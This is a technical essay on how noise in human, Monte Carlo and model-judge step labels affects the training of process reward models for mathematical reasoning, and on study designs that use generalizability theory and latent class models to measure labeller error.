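Developers who collect several labels for each step can train on the share that are positive, known as a soft label. Three acceptances and two rejections give a target of 0.6 instead of the majority label of 1. With unlimited data, soft labels and single labels lead to the same score, the share of labellers who would accept the step.

The case for soft labels is stronger when data is limited. A large model can partly memorise its training set, which pushes its score for a disputed step towards whichever single label that step received. A soft label keeps the score near 0.6 even if the model memorises it. It also reduces the noise from each step, since the average of five independent labels has a fifth of the variance of one. But for the same money, a developer could label five times as many steps once each and cover more kinds of mathematics.

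A majority vote removes the spread, which can help when labellers make independent slips. If three people label each step, the target for a sound step rises from 0.95 to 0.993, and the target for the wrong step falls from 0.30 to 0.216. The correct 35-step solution then has a product of 0.78 and the flawed one 0.20, so the ranking is right again. But if 70% of labellers accept a persuasive mistake, the vote raises its target from 0.70 to 0.78.

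Relabelling by the PRM itself carries the same risk. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* changes labels that strongly conflict with the model's predictions, assuming that few labels are wrong and that the model is more likely to be right. This works when a labeller occasionally slips on a familiar kind of step. But if most labellers accepted a mistake, the model would learn to accept it too, and relabelling could overturn the few correct rejections.

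Soft labels would preserve those rejections, but a 70–30 split could come from a mistake that most labellers missed or from a true claim that some wanted proved. To tell these apart, developers would need to record labellers' reasons as well as their verdicts. They could then train the PRM on separate targets for soundness and justification, so that it could score the claim about squares as true but unproved.

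## Training experiments with noisy step labels

PRMs trained on human labels find errors much better than PRMs trained on raw Monte Carlo labels, though PRMs trained on cleaned Monte Carlo labels can do as well. These experiments provide little evidence of how much human labelling mistakes harm training, because hardly any of them change only the human labels.

### One PRM800K model, scored four ways

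Lightman and colleagues trained their large PRM to give each step separate probabilities of being positive, neutral and negative. When scoring a step, they could count the neutral probability as positive or as negative. They tried both, with two ways of combining step scores, in the best-of-1,860 test:

| | Product of step scores | Lowest step score |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral counts as positive | 78.2% | 77.6% |
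| Neutral counts as negative | 77.4% | 77.8% |

The best and worst results differ by four of the 500 test problems. Counting neutral as negative slightly lowers accuracy with the product and slightly raises it with the minimum, so it has no consistent effect.

This is a weak test of whether unclear rules do harm, because all four results come from one trained model and one set of labels. If some labellers called a true but slow step neutral and others called it negative, the model learned from that mixture, and rescoring can't undo that. Best-of-N is also less sensitive to changes in scoring, because it compares solutions to the same problem. If most of them open by restating the problem, counting restatements as negative lowers most of their scores together. A better test would have people label the same solutions under two versions of the rules, then train a PRM on each set of labels.

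### Solutions chosen to fool the current PRM

The labellers for PRM800K mostly saw persuasive wrong solutions. In each round of the main phase, Lightman and colleagues used their current PRM to rank many solutions to each problem, sent labellers the highest-scoring ones with wrong answers, and retrained the PRM on all the labels so far.

These solutions are chosen because the PRM must be wrong about at least one step in each, unless the answer check has failed. But they are also the most likely to fool a person. If a labeller passes a persuasive error, the retrained PRM will tend to score that error higher, and similar solutions become more likely to appear in the next round. Another labeller may then catch the error, but if most miss it, more wrong labels of the same kind enter the dataset.

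The team could not afford to test this selection method with human labellers, so it ran a small-scale simulation. A small PRM, trained on one solution per problem, scored 1,000 solutions to each problem. The team filled 80% of each training set with the wrong-answer solutions that scored highest and 20% with the highest-scoring of the remaining solutions. The large PRM then labelled the steps. The team estimated from the slopes of two fitted lines that this selection was 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing solutions at random.

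That figure leaves out any extra mistakes that people make on persuasive solutions. Suppose labellers accept 10% of wrong steps in ordinary solutions and 30% in persuasive ones, and reject 5% of sound steps in both. By the formula for how many labels a PRM needs, a label on a persuasive solution would be worth about 58% as much as one on an ordinary solution, and the 2.6-fold gain would shrink to about 1.5-fold. In the simulation, the team also tried retraining the small PRM between rounds of labelling, but the process became unstable for reasons they could not diagnose, and the final models were no better.

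Another small-scale experiment comes closer to testing label noise. The researchers trained ORMs on identical solutions, labeled either by final-answer checks or by the large PRM's verdicts. The ORMs trained on the PRM's verdicts performed noticeably better. The researchers think this is because final-answer checks accept solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning, so their labels contain more false acceptances.

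### Human, Monte Carlo and model-judge labels

Zheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on PRM800K and compared it with five public PRMs on ProcessBench. The benchmark's F1 score is the harmonic mean of the share of faulty solutions in which the PRM finds the exact first error and the share of correct solutions that it passes. A PRM that passes every solution therefore scores zero. The PRM800K model scored 56.5, the three public PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels scored between 26.6 and 31.5, and the better of the other two scored 42.1.

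Those PRMs started from different language models, which could explain some of the gap. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, removed that difference in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on four sets of labels. Two of the sets covered the same 860,000 solutions, one labelled by the Monte Carlo method and the other by a larger language model acting as judge.

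| Source of the labels | Samples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, MATH-SHEPHERD data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Monte Carlo, Qwen data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model judge, same Qwen data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Only the two middle rows isolate the effect of the labels, and training on the judge's labels scored 6.4 points higher than training on Monte Carlo labels. The human-labeled data used different problems and solutions, and the solutions were deliberately chosen to include persuasive errors. Any of these differences could have helped. The sample counts may also use different units, since 264,000 is far more than the number of solutions in PRM800K.

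However, some of these differences should have worked against the human labels. PRM800K covers only MATH problems, yet the model trained on it did best on both olympiad-level sources. ProcessBench solutions come from Qwen and Llama models, so they resemble the Qwen data more than they resemble PRM800K. But people labelled both PRM800K and ProcessBench by looking for the first error, so the two probably share some conventions.

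The separate accuracies show what kind of mistakes each set of labels teaches. These are the results for the easiest and hardest sources:

| Source of the labels | Grade school: errors found | Grade school: correct solutions passed | Omni-MATH: errors found | Omni-MATH: correct solutions passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Qwen data | 62.3% | 91.2% | 12.1% | 54.4% |
| Model judge, same Qwen data | 44.0% | 99.0% | 22.3% | 95.4% |
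| People, PRM800K | 53.1% | 95.3% | 29.8% | 86.3% |

Monte Carlo labels gave the best F1 on grade-school problems, where the model that continues a solution can nearly always finish it correctly. On olympiad problems, that model often fails even from a sound step, which then gets labeled "incorrect". A PRM trained on such labels could easily learn to score sound steps in hard problems too low. The judge's labels produced a PRM that passed almost every correct solution but missed most errors.

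These scores depend on more than label quality. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scored 61.2 on ProcessBench when it voted over eight attempts, but the small PRM trained on its labels scored only 46.5. The gap between that 46.5 and the 56.5 from training on human labels is therefore a poor measure of how much better people label than the judge does.

### Why best-of-8 gives a different order

In best-of-8, training on the human labels gave the lowest score of the three main sets, and training on the Qwen team's Monte Carlo labels gave the highest. The scores differed by at most one percentage point, and every model did worse than a majority vote over the eight answers (66.2%).

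Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the fact that best-of-8 counts only final answers. A PRM therefore loses credit if it rejects a solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning and picks a careful one with a wrong answer. ProcessBench contains 521 solutions with right answers and faulty steps. Averaged over the four sources, the PRM800K model found the error in 38.2% of these, compared with 3.8% for the same model trained on MATH-SHEPHERD data.

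A Monte Carlo label predicts whether the final answer will be correct, and best-of-8 rewards correct final answers. The comparison even put the Monte Carlo models at a disadvantage, because the team multiplied the step scores for every model. In a separate test, Monte Carlo models did better when the team used only the last step's score, while the human-label and judge-label models did better with the product or minimum of the step scores.

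Results also depend on which model writes the solutions. In *SCAN*'s best-of-8 test on solutions from the weaker Llama-3.1-8B, the PRM800K model beat majority voting, 56.3% to 53.2%. An experiment on human label errors that reported only best-of-N results could therefore miss a loss in the PRM's ability to find mistakes.

### Where the ranking stands in 2026

PRMs trained on raw Monte Carlo labels still perform badly. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* reported an F1 of 30.4 for such a model in January 2026, and *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* reported 27.7 in April.

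Filtered machine labels can produce a better PRM than PRM800K. Zhang and colleagues labelled 3 million solutions by both automatic methods and kept the 1.5 million for which both methods placed the error at the same step. A PRM trained on these scored 73.5, against 56.5 for the same starting model trained on PRM800K. Filtering alone can't explain this result. When the team filtered its 860,000 solutions in the same way, a PRM trained on the remaining 40% was only about as good as the one trained on the judge's labels. The larger dataset therefore probably mattered a great deal.

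The starting model matters too. PRM800K still added almost nine points to the recent model that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained, taking it to 83.0.

So human labels clearly beat raw Monte Carlo labels, but it is still uncertain how they compare with a good judge's labels. People and a judge did not label the same solutions in any of these comparisons. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey from August, repeats the finding that automatic step labels can lag behind human ones. Its source appears to be the Qwen study, so it adds no new evidence.

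### Softening labels near the marked error

*SCAN* addresses two mistakes in Monte Carlo labelling. A weak model may fail to finish from a sound step, which puts the first error too early, while a strong model may repair a wrong step, which puts it too late. The method works as follows:

1. Sample 64 or 128 solutions to each training problem. The share with the right answer is the model's "self-confidence" on that problem.
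2. Keep only problems with high self-confidence, and accept their right-answer solutions as entirely correct.
3. In the wrong-answer solutions, continue eight times from each step. The first step from which every continuation fails becomes the marked error.
4. For the two steps before the marked error, replace the label of 1 with the share of successful continuations divided by self-confidence, up to a maximum of 1.

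If the model solves a problem 75% of the time and succeeds in three of eight continuations from a step just before the marked error, the step's label is 0.375/0.75 = 0.5. Dividing by the model's success rate on the problem keeps sound steps from getting lower labels just because the model is weak.

The paper's headline gain, from 19.9 to 59.1 on ProcessBench, overstates the benefit of handling noise because 19.9 is the score of the starting model when asked to find errors, not the score of a PRM trained on noisy labels. A fairer comparison is between two PRMs, each trained on 100,000 solutions that a larger model had also checked. The one without the noise treatment scored 52.5 and the one with it scored 60.8, a gain of 8.3 points.

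Even this gain may be slightly overstated, because the team also used ProcessBench to study the noise and to compare different numbers of softened steps. Step 2 also does not fix the errors that arise when a solution reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning, a limitation the researchers acknowledge.

The final PRM, trained on 197,000 solutions, had a slightly higher average score than the PRM800K model (59.1 against 56.5). On OlympiadBench, it found more errors (44.2% against 35.7%) but accepted only 47.8% of correct solutions, compared with 87.3% for the PRM800K model. A developer who needs to accept correct solutions to hard problems might reasonably prefer the PRM800K model despite its lower average.

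### Letting the PRM revise its labels

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* gives an example of a wrong step that a Monte Carlo-trained PRM scored 88.9 out of 100. The step is from a solution for the prime factors of 10,101, and it treats 481 as prime, although 481 is 13 × 37. The Monte Carlo method labels such a step correct if a model continuing from it fixes the mistake and reaches the right answer.

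The team's remedy has two stages. First, a language model checks whether each successful continuation explicitly corrects the step being labelled. If it does, the continuation counts as a failure. Second, the team trains a PRM on the revised labels and uses it to rescore every step. Where the PRM's score differs from the label by more than a set threshold, the score replaces the label. The team then trains again and repeats the process for three rounds, with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

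All the models in the comparison learned from the same 128,000 solutions:

| Training labels | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Raw Monte Carlo | 30.4 | 71.5% |
| After checking for self-correction | 44.3 | 74.7% |
| After three rounds of relabelling as well | 57.4 | 75.9% |

The gain from 30.4 to 44.3 is well controlled, because only the labels changed, but it is surprisingly large given how little label accuracy improved. Measured against PRM800K's human labels, checking for self-correction raised accuracy only from 66.5% to 69.3% for the model used to continue solutions. The check specifically removes false acceptances, which may have a disproportionate effect. The accuracy figures also come from a different set of solutions, and mistakes in the human labels could hide part of the improvement.

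The second gain is harder to interpret because each round of relabelling also adds a round of training, and the main results include no PRM that received the same extra training on unchanged labels. Extra training alone seems unlikely to explain the gain, though, because *SCAN* found that repeated passes over synthetic labels quickly led to overfitting.

### Choosing which solutions to train on

Li and colleagues select which solutions to train on and leave the step labels unchanged. Their process reward models (PRMs) score reasoning about images, and the full dataset has 565,000 solutions with Monte Carlo labels. Each step's label is based on 16 continuations, and positive labels are often wrong when only one or two of those continuations reach the correct answer.

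They give each solution the score

$$[\,p(1-p)+0.05\,]\times R$$

where *p* is the share of its steps labelled positive and *R* is the average success rate of those positive steps. The first factor favours solutions that mix right and wrong steps, and the second favours reliable positive labels. If four of six steps are positive with an average success rate of 0.7, the solution scores 0.19. If all six are positive with a rate of 0.95, it scores only 0.05.

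Training one of the two starting models on the best-scoring 10% of solutions gave an F1 of 65.46 on VisualProcessBench, a benchmark with human step labels, compared with 62.86 for a random 10% and 65.12 for the full dataset. For the other model, the best-scoring 10% gave 64.63, which was above the random 10% (61.99) but below the full dataset (65.57).

Most of the benefit doesn't seem to come from avoiding noise. The team tried other ways of choosing a quarter of the data with the first model:

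| How the team chose 25% of the solutions | F1 |
|---|---|
| Both factors | 65.46 |
| Preferring a mix of right and wrong steps | 64.70 |
| Lowest average success rates | 64.18 |
| At random | 63.37 |
| Reliability of positive labels only | 62.75 |

Choosing solutions by reliability alone did worse than choosing them at random. It also did worse than choosing the solutions with the lowest success rates, whose positive labels are the noisiest. Only about 3.6% of steps in the full dataset have a negative label, so the PRM seems to gain more from seeing additional errors than from cleaner positive labels. Differences of less than a point mean little, because with the second model, increasing the random sample from 10% to 15% lowered the score by more than two points.

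### What carries over to human labels

These methods rely on researchers knowing how Monte Carlo labels go wrong. The errors depend on the model that continues the solution, and researchers can measure its success rate, sample more continuations or switch to a stronger model. A single human label has no success rate, and if a hurried labeller wrongly accepts 481 as prime, researchers have no continuation to inspect for a correction.

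*SCAN* divides by self-confidence to adjust for the ability of whoever produced the label, much as a many-facet model adjusts for a human labeller's severity. To make a similar adjustment to human labels, developers would have to estimate each labeller's severity from steps with known labels or steps that several people had labelled. Softening labels would help only if people tend to mark errors late, and none of these studies tested whether they do.

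Relabelling by the PRM can't correct mistakes that most labellers share, and a gain on Monte Carlo labels doesn't show how common such mistakes are in human labels.

A developer could easily apply agreement filtering to human labels by keeping only the solutions on which a person and a model mark the same first error. This would remove many careless labels, but it would also discard labels where the person caught an error that the model missed, which are among the most valuable a person can provide.

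Li and colleagues' preference for mixed solutions could be counterproductive on PRM800K. If a labeller stops at the first error, a faulty solution has one negative label, and with *n* labels the mixture term is (*n* − 1)/*n*². The term is 0.25 when the error is at step 2 and 0.09 when it is at step 10. Selection would therefore favour solutions marked wrong early, including those in which a strict labeller had rejected a sound step.

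The results on soft Monte Carlo labels don't carry over to soft labels based on human judgments. Zhang and colleagues found that hard labels clearly beat soft ones once they had filtered their data, and Li and colleagues found the same on their full dataset (65.12 against 61.54 with the first model). But a soft Monte Carlo label is a model's success rate, which can be low for a sound step in a hard problem. The share of people who accept a step measures something else, and training on it could still help.

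### Adding errors on purpose

The most direct experiment is to add known errors to the labels and retrain. Jia and colleagues did this on a balanced version of PRM800K with their method, which learns step scores from whole-solution labels. They replaced 5% to 20% of the correct solutions with faulty ones but kept the label "correct". When they replaced 20%, average F1 on ProcessBench fell from 64.31 to 61.95.

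The loss of 2.4 points is small, but it doesn't reliably indicate how much harm human labelling errors do, because the experiment adds only false acceptances, and only to labels for whole solutions. It doesn't include strict labellers or disagreements about where an error begins or how much proof a step needs. The noise rate also treats obvious slips and persuasive errors alike, although persuasive errors can do more harm.

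*DC-W2S* (2026) uses several labels for each step of reasoning about biology. A language model judges each step from three perspectives, other models supply Monte Carlo labels, and a majority vote decides the label. All the labellers are software, so the paper doesn't show whether adding a second or third human labeller would improve a PRM.

None of the experiments described here varied how many people labeled each step, trained a PRM on the spread of their labels, or added errors that match measured patterns of human disagreement.

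## Study designs that would measure the noise

Suppose Ben marks a correct trigonometry step as incorrect and nobody else labels it. His label alone doesn't show whether the step is so hard to follow that most people would reject it, Ben is stricter than most people, or he clicked carelessly.

Collecting more steps with one label each helps only a little in measuring label noise. Suppose one annotator, Ben, rejects 30% of his steps and another, Ana, rejects 20% of hers. If the researchers assigned solutions at random, Ben is probably stricter. Otherwise, he may have been given worse solutions. In either case, the researchers can't tell which of Ben's rejections Ana would also have made.

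Lightman and colleagues report that 73.1% of the labelled steps in PRM800K are correct. If each label counts as 1 or 0, the total variance is 0.731 × 0.269, or about 0.20. Part of it reflects real differences between steps and the rest is noise. Measuring how large each part is requires several people to label the same steps.

### Splitting the variance into its sources

Generalizability theory is a set of methods for dividing measurement error among its sources, such as the labeller and the rules, whereas classical test theory leaves the error undivided. Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out generalizability theory in a 1972 book, and *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2003) summarizes it. It remains one of the three main frameworks in the reliability chapter of *Educational Measurement* (2026), a standard handbook. The theory estimates how much each source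 of variation matters overall, while rater models describe individual labellers' habits.

A generalizability study (G study) estimates the variance from each source. A decision study (D study) then uses those estimates to predict how reliable other designs would be, for example with five labellers instead of three.

A design is crossed if every labeller labels the same steps, and nested if each labeller labels different ones. Steps are nested within solutions because each step belongs to only one solution. Tavakol and Brennan (2013), in *Medical education assessment*, describe the same structure in an exam where every student answers 40 questions, ten on each of four medical cases.

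Suppose every labeller labels every step under every version of the rules. The label that labeller *l* gives to step *s* of solution *i* under rules *r* is the overall average μ plus eleven effects:

$$X = \mu + \nu_i + \nu_{s:i} + \nu_l + \nu_r + \nu_{il} + \nu_{sl:i} + \nu_{ir} + \nu_{sr:i} + \nu_{lr} + \nu_{ilr} + \nu_{slr:i}$$

The colon means "within". The effects are uncorrelated, so the total variance is the sum of eleven variance components, one for each effect.

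| Variance components | What large values would mean |
|---|---|
| σ²(i), σ²(s:i) | Solutions, and the steps within them, differ in how many people would accept them |
| σ²(l) | Some labellers are stricter than others on everything |
| σ²(r) | One version of the rules is stricter overall |
| σ²(il), σ²(sl:i) | Labellers disagree about particular solutions or particular steps |
| σ²(ir), σ²(sr:i) | Changing the rules changes the labels of particular solutions or steps |
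| σ²(lr), σ²(ilr) | Labellers respond differently to a change of rules, in general or on particular solutions |
| σ²(slr:i) | Whatever remains, including slips |

For ranking steps under a single version of the rules, two quantities matter. The step variance is the real difference between steps, including differences between the solutions they come from. The residual variance combines disagreements about particular steps with slips. With *n* labellers per step, Brennan's generalizability coefficient is

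$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2(\text{step})}{\sigma^2(\text{step}) + \sigma^2(\text{residual})/n}$$

If the step variance were 0.10 and the residual variance 0.09, the coefficient would be 0.10/0.19 = 0.53 with one labeller, 0.77 with three and 0.85 with five. These variances are invented, though their sum is close to the total for PRM800K. Each additional labeller raises the coefficient by less, and it would take nine in total to pass 0.90.

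These results apply only to the kind of material studied. In Brennan's blood pressure example, a single systolic reading in a laboratory had a reliability of 0.84, but the average of six readings at home reached only 0.79. Reliability could easily differ as much between short arithmetic and olympiad proofs, so they need separate estimates.

### When the label itself matters

The coefficient above leaves out general strictness. If the same people label every step, a strict labeller lowers all the averages equally and the ranking stays the same. But a PRM learns the labels themselves, and developers multiply its scores, compare them with cut-offs or use them as rewards. For such uses, Brennan's index of dependability, Φ, also counts the labeller variance as error:

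$$\Phi = \frac{\sigma^2(\text{step})}{\sigma^2(\text{step}) + [\sigma^2(\text{labeller}) + \sigma^2(\text{residual})]/n}$$

Suppose the labeller variance is 0.01, which means that labellers' acceptance rates typically differ from the average by ten percentage points.

| Labellers per step | Ranking steps that the same people labelled | Using the labels themselves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
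| 3 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

With these figures, two labellers would agree on 80% of steps and have a kappa of about 0.50, the same as the index for one labeller.

The last column is also the right one for ranking steps from different solutions in a dataset like PRM800K. Different people labelled those solutions, so a step can rank low because its labeller was strict. This doesn't affect rankings within a single solution, because the same person labelled all of its steps.

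Unclear rules can do more damage than strictness, and a study that uses only one version of the rules can't detect this damage. Suppose 0.03 of the variance comes from steps whose labels depend on which version people follow, such as the unproved claim about squares in the pen problem. If everyone follows the same version, that 0.03 looks like a real difference between steps, so the step variance seems to be 0.13 and the residual only 0.06.

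| Labellers per step | Reliability under one version of the rules | Reliability across versions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.77 |

The middle column is correct for a developer who will only use those rules, while the last column applies to someone who trains on PRM800K and tests on ProcessBench. Adding labellers cannot raise the figure in the last column above 0.77, because they would all be following the same version of the rules.

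Brennan gives an example of this kind of limit from a Californian science assessment. Pupils did five practical tasks, and the reliability of their average score with one rater was 0.70. The classical formula predicts that doubling the number of scores would raise this to 0.82. Using ten tasks with one rater would do so, but adding a second rater to the original five would raise it only to 0.72. Pupils' results varied a great deal from task to task, and adding a rater doesn't reduce the error from that variation.

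### Estimating error rates without an answer key

Variance components measure how consistent the labels are. To correct a PRM's training loss, developers also need to know how often annotators accept wrong steps and reject correct ones. Measuring those rates directly requires knowing which steps are wrong, and developers rarely do.

Two labellers aren't enough. Suppose Ana and Ben both label the same 100 steps.

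| | Ben rejects | Ben accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana rejects** | 10 | 2 |
| **Ana accepts** | 15 | 73 |

If Ana is always right, 12 steps are wrong, and Ben missed two of them and rejected 15 sound ones. If Ben is always right, 25 steps are wrong, and Ana missed 15 of them. Both explanations fit the table, and so do many others in which Ana and Ben both make some mistakes.

The table has four counts, but they must add up to 100, so only three are independent. That is too few to determine the five unknowns, which are the share of wrong steps and two error rates for each labeller. *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) describes the same problem in medical tests.

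| Labellers | Unknowns, two labels | Independent frequencies, two labels | Unknowns, three labels | Independent frequencies, three labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 14 | 8 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 20 | 26 |

Three labellers are therefore the minimum in a single population, with or without a neutral label. Their mistakes must also be independent given the step's true label. Their labels must be better than chance, because otherwise a solution that swaps errors and sound steps would fit the data equally well.

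Having enough frequencies doesn't guarantee precise estimates. In Walter and Irwig's example, three radiologists examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men for thickening of the lining around the lungs. An estimated 5.4% of the men had the condition, and the radiologists missed an estimated 24%, 36% and 25% of cases. The standard errors of those miss rates were 11 to 17 percentage points, because so few men had the condition. Treating the majority verdict as the truth gave lower miss rates of 15%, 25% and 16%. Errors in solutions with right answers can be just as rare, so estimates of how often labelers miss them would also be imprecise.

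Two labellers can be enough to estimate error rates if they label two populations with different shares of wrong steps. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, show that this gives six independent frequencies for six unknowns. They compared two skin tests for tuberculosis in a school district, where an estimated 2.7% of people had the disease, and in a sanatorium, where 72% did. They estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. Other researchers had found miss rates of 3.0% and 3.3% in patients with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis.

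The method assumes that each test has the same error rates in both populations, and that would be hard to defend for step labels. Errors are not equally easy to see in solutions with right and wrong final answers, the most obvious pair of populations. Solutions to the same problems by a weak and a strong model would be a better pair, but the strong model's mistakes are probably subtler, so using a third labeller is safer.

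Many projects come close to having three independent labels for each solution. *MR-GSM8K* (2023), a benchmark of grade-school solutions, and *MR-Ben* both used two annotators and a controller who decided disputes. For a correct-or-incorrect verdict, this gives five independent frequencies for seven unknowns (the share of correct solutions and two error rates for each of the three labellers), even if the controller doesn't see the annotators' labels. Sending the controller a random sample of undisputed solutions as well would supply the missing two frequencies. *MR-GSM8K* did give a random half of its questions a second round of quality control, but it did so to find inconsistencies in the existing labels, so the second round doesn't count as an independent judgement.

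### Mistakes that labellers share

All these counts assume that one labeller's mistake tells us nothing about whether another labeller will make it too. Persuasive errors break that assumption.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 steps are wrong. Fifty contain obvious errors, and each of three labellers independently catches 90% of those. The other 50 contain persuasive errors that all three labellers accept. No labeller rejects a correct step. We would expect the same labels if only 50 steps were wrong and each labeller independently missed 10% of them, so a model fitted to these labels alone would estimate a false acceptance rate of 10%, when the true rate is 55%. Adding more labellers with the same blind spot wouldn't correct the estimate.

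Shared mistakes can also make a good labeller look bad. Walter and Irwig warn that a person's error rates may seem high only because the others make the same mistakes. A mathematician who caught the 50 persuasive errors would appear to be rejecting sound steps.

With four or more labellers, researchers have more observed frequencies than they need to estimate the model, so they can check whether the assumption of independence fits. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones, 2024) evaluates the usual checks on simulated data from four medical tests, two of which tend to miss the same patients. It covers 504 versions of this scenario, each simulated 1,000 times.

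The checks detected a problem in 65% to 74% of datasets but identified the right pair of tests only 10% to 12% of the time. They flagged the two independent tests in 50% to 65% of cases. When the dependence was ignored, the estimated share of patients that the linked tests detected was typically about nine percentage points too high, and sometimes as much as 40.

To measure the noise in step labels, a study needs some steps that the researchers know to be correct or incorrect by other means. A program can check arithmetic, and the proof assistant Lean can refute some false claims. For the rest, specialists could spend hours on a step that labellers judge in a minute. Inserting errors on purpose takes less work, but those errors may be easier to spot than the ones language models make.

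### A study that would separate the sources

The proposed study would recruit 24 labellers and randomly assign 12 to each of two versions of the labelling rules. Labellers would accept a well-known fact without proof under one version and require a justification under the other.

| Part of the study | Solutions | Labellers per solution | Solution labellings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed core | 60 | 24 | 1,440 |
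| Linked blocks | 480 | 6 (3 from each group) | 2,880 |
| Repeats after a month | 20 from the core | 24 | 480 |

At ten minutes per solution, the 4,800 labellings would take 800 hours, or about 33 hours per person. At the pace of the Hard2Verify annotators, the same work would take 7,200 hours, so a first study should use school and ordinary competition problems.

The core gives direct estimates of the variance components because everyone labels the same steps. Labellers would have to judge whether each step follows from the lines before it, including steps after an error. If they stopped at the first error, stricter people would label fewer steps and the design would no longer be crossed. Researchers could still work out each person's first-error label from these judgements. They should also ask labellers to judge soundness, justification and progress separately.

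**The linked blocks** cover more mathematics at lower cost. Three people from each group would label each solution, with the combination changing between solutions. Any two members of a group would share about 22 solutions besides the core. These overlaps would let us measure everyone's severity on one scale, which separate batches wouldn't.

**The repeats** separate slips from settled opinions. In the core, each person labels each step once, so the residual variance contains both. Suppose people's second labels differ from their first on 8% of steps. Slips then account for 0.04 (half of 8%) of the 0.09 residual variance in the earlier example, and settled differences of opinion for the other 0.05. Labellers shouldn't see their old labels or know which solutions are repeats, because remembering their answers would make slips look rarer than they are.

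Each labeller would use only one version of the rules, because habits learned from one version might carry over to the other. This makes some sources of variation impossible to separate, such as a labeller's general strictness and their reaction to the version they used. Researchers could still measure the difference between the versions, both overall and for each step. If 11 of 12 people accept the claim about squares under one version and two of 12 under the other, the rules explain most of the disagreement. If six of 12 accept it under both, rewriting the rules in this way hasn't helped.

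The blocks can also test how presentation affects labels. The study would randomly assign 120 of the 480 solutions to each of four formats, which would divide the text into either the model's original lines or longer logical steps, and either show or hide the correct final answer. Lightman and colleagues showed the answer because it can help labellers clear up their own misunderstandings. Seeing the answer could also make labellers less careful when a solution reaches it, and nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger for step labels.

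Half of the solutions should have correct final answers, compared with only 14.2% in PRM800K. If a fifth of correct-answer solutions contain an error, a sample of 540 with PRM800K's mix would include about 15 such solutions, and an estimated miss rate of 50% would have a margin of error of at least 25 percentage points. If half of the 540 had correct answers, the sample would include 54 such solutions and the margin would be about 13 points. Researchers would then have to reweight the results before applying them to a dataset with a different mix.

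### Why the number of labellers matters so much

The design needs 24 people for 540 solutions because some questions depend on the number of labellers rather than on how much they label. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) compared two human raters with seven AI raters on essays by 30 students. Two people provide very little information about how much raters in general differ in strictness. If researchers estimated the standard deviation of strictness at 0.10 from two labellers, the 95% interval would run from 0.04 to above the largest possible value. With two groups of 12, it would run from about 0.08 to 0.14.

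The same applies when comparing the two versions of the rules. If acceptance rates have a standard deviation of 0.10 within each group, the difference between the groups has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, no matter how many solutions people label.

In *Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026), three Bangla speakers rated emoji summaries of 290 sentences by eight language models, in a fully crossed design. A conventional analysis, which treats only the sentences as a sample, found significant differences in 19 of the 28 pairs of models. When the raters were treated as a sample too, none of the differences was significant. Removing a single rater changed the winning model in two of three cases.

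They calculate that with three raters, no number of sentences would make the ranking reliable by the usual standard of 0.8, but that 27 raters would be enough. The figure of 27 is probably too low. The usual estimate of the variance between models starts by subtracting the mean square for model-by-rater disagreement (20.25 in their data) from the mean square for models (11.85). The result is negative, which researchers normally treat as zero, and with zero variance between models, no number of raters would be enough. Their main point still holds, because adding sentences can't average out disagreements between three raters about which models are better.

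Judging algebra is much less a matter of taste than judging emoji summaries, so step labels should need fewer labellers. But the same mistake is possible whenever two or three labellers compare the reasoning of several models, as in Uesato and colleagues' ranking of ten systems.

### Training on one, three or five labels per step

The study above would measure the noise but not its effect on a PRM. To measure that effect, researchers could spend the same labelling budget in three ways and train the same model on each set of labels.

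| Labels per step | Solutions | Solution labellings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| 3 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| 5 | 3,000 | 15,000 |

Researchers could reduce the number of labellings from 45,000 to 31,000 by reusing labels across the sets. The three-label set would include three of the five labels for each of the first 3,000 solutions, and the single-label set would include one label for each of the first 5,000. At the 2 US dollars per entry that the LSR-Ben pilot paid, the labelling would cost 62,000 dollars.

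There is a good theoretical argument for single labels. Suppose a PRM has to learn how often people accept a certain kind of step, and the researchers can afford *B* labels. With *n* labels per step, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{n\,\sigma^2(\text{step}) + \sigma^2(\text{residual})}{B}$$

With the earlier values of 0.10 and 0.09, this is 0.19/*B* for one label per step, 0.39/*B* for three and 0.59/*B* for five. A repeated label provides information only about the labellers, while a label on a new step also provides information about the mathematics. The advantage of labelling new steps shrinks if steps of that kind are very similar, but repeating labels is never better on this measure.

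They could still produce a better PRM. The formula leaves out memorisation by large models and the slips that a majority vote would remove. If flawed solutions with right answers are hard to find, researchers may do better to label each one carefully than to look for more.

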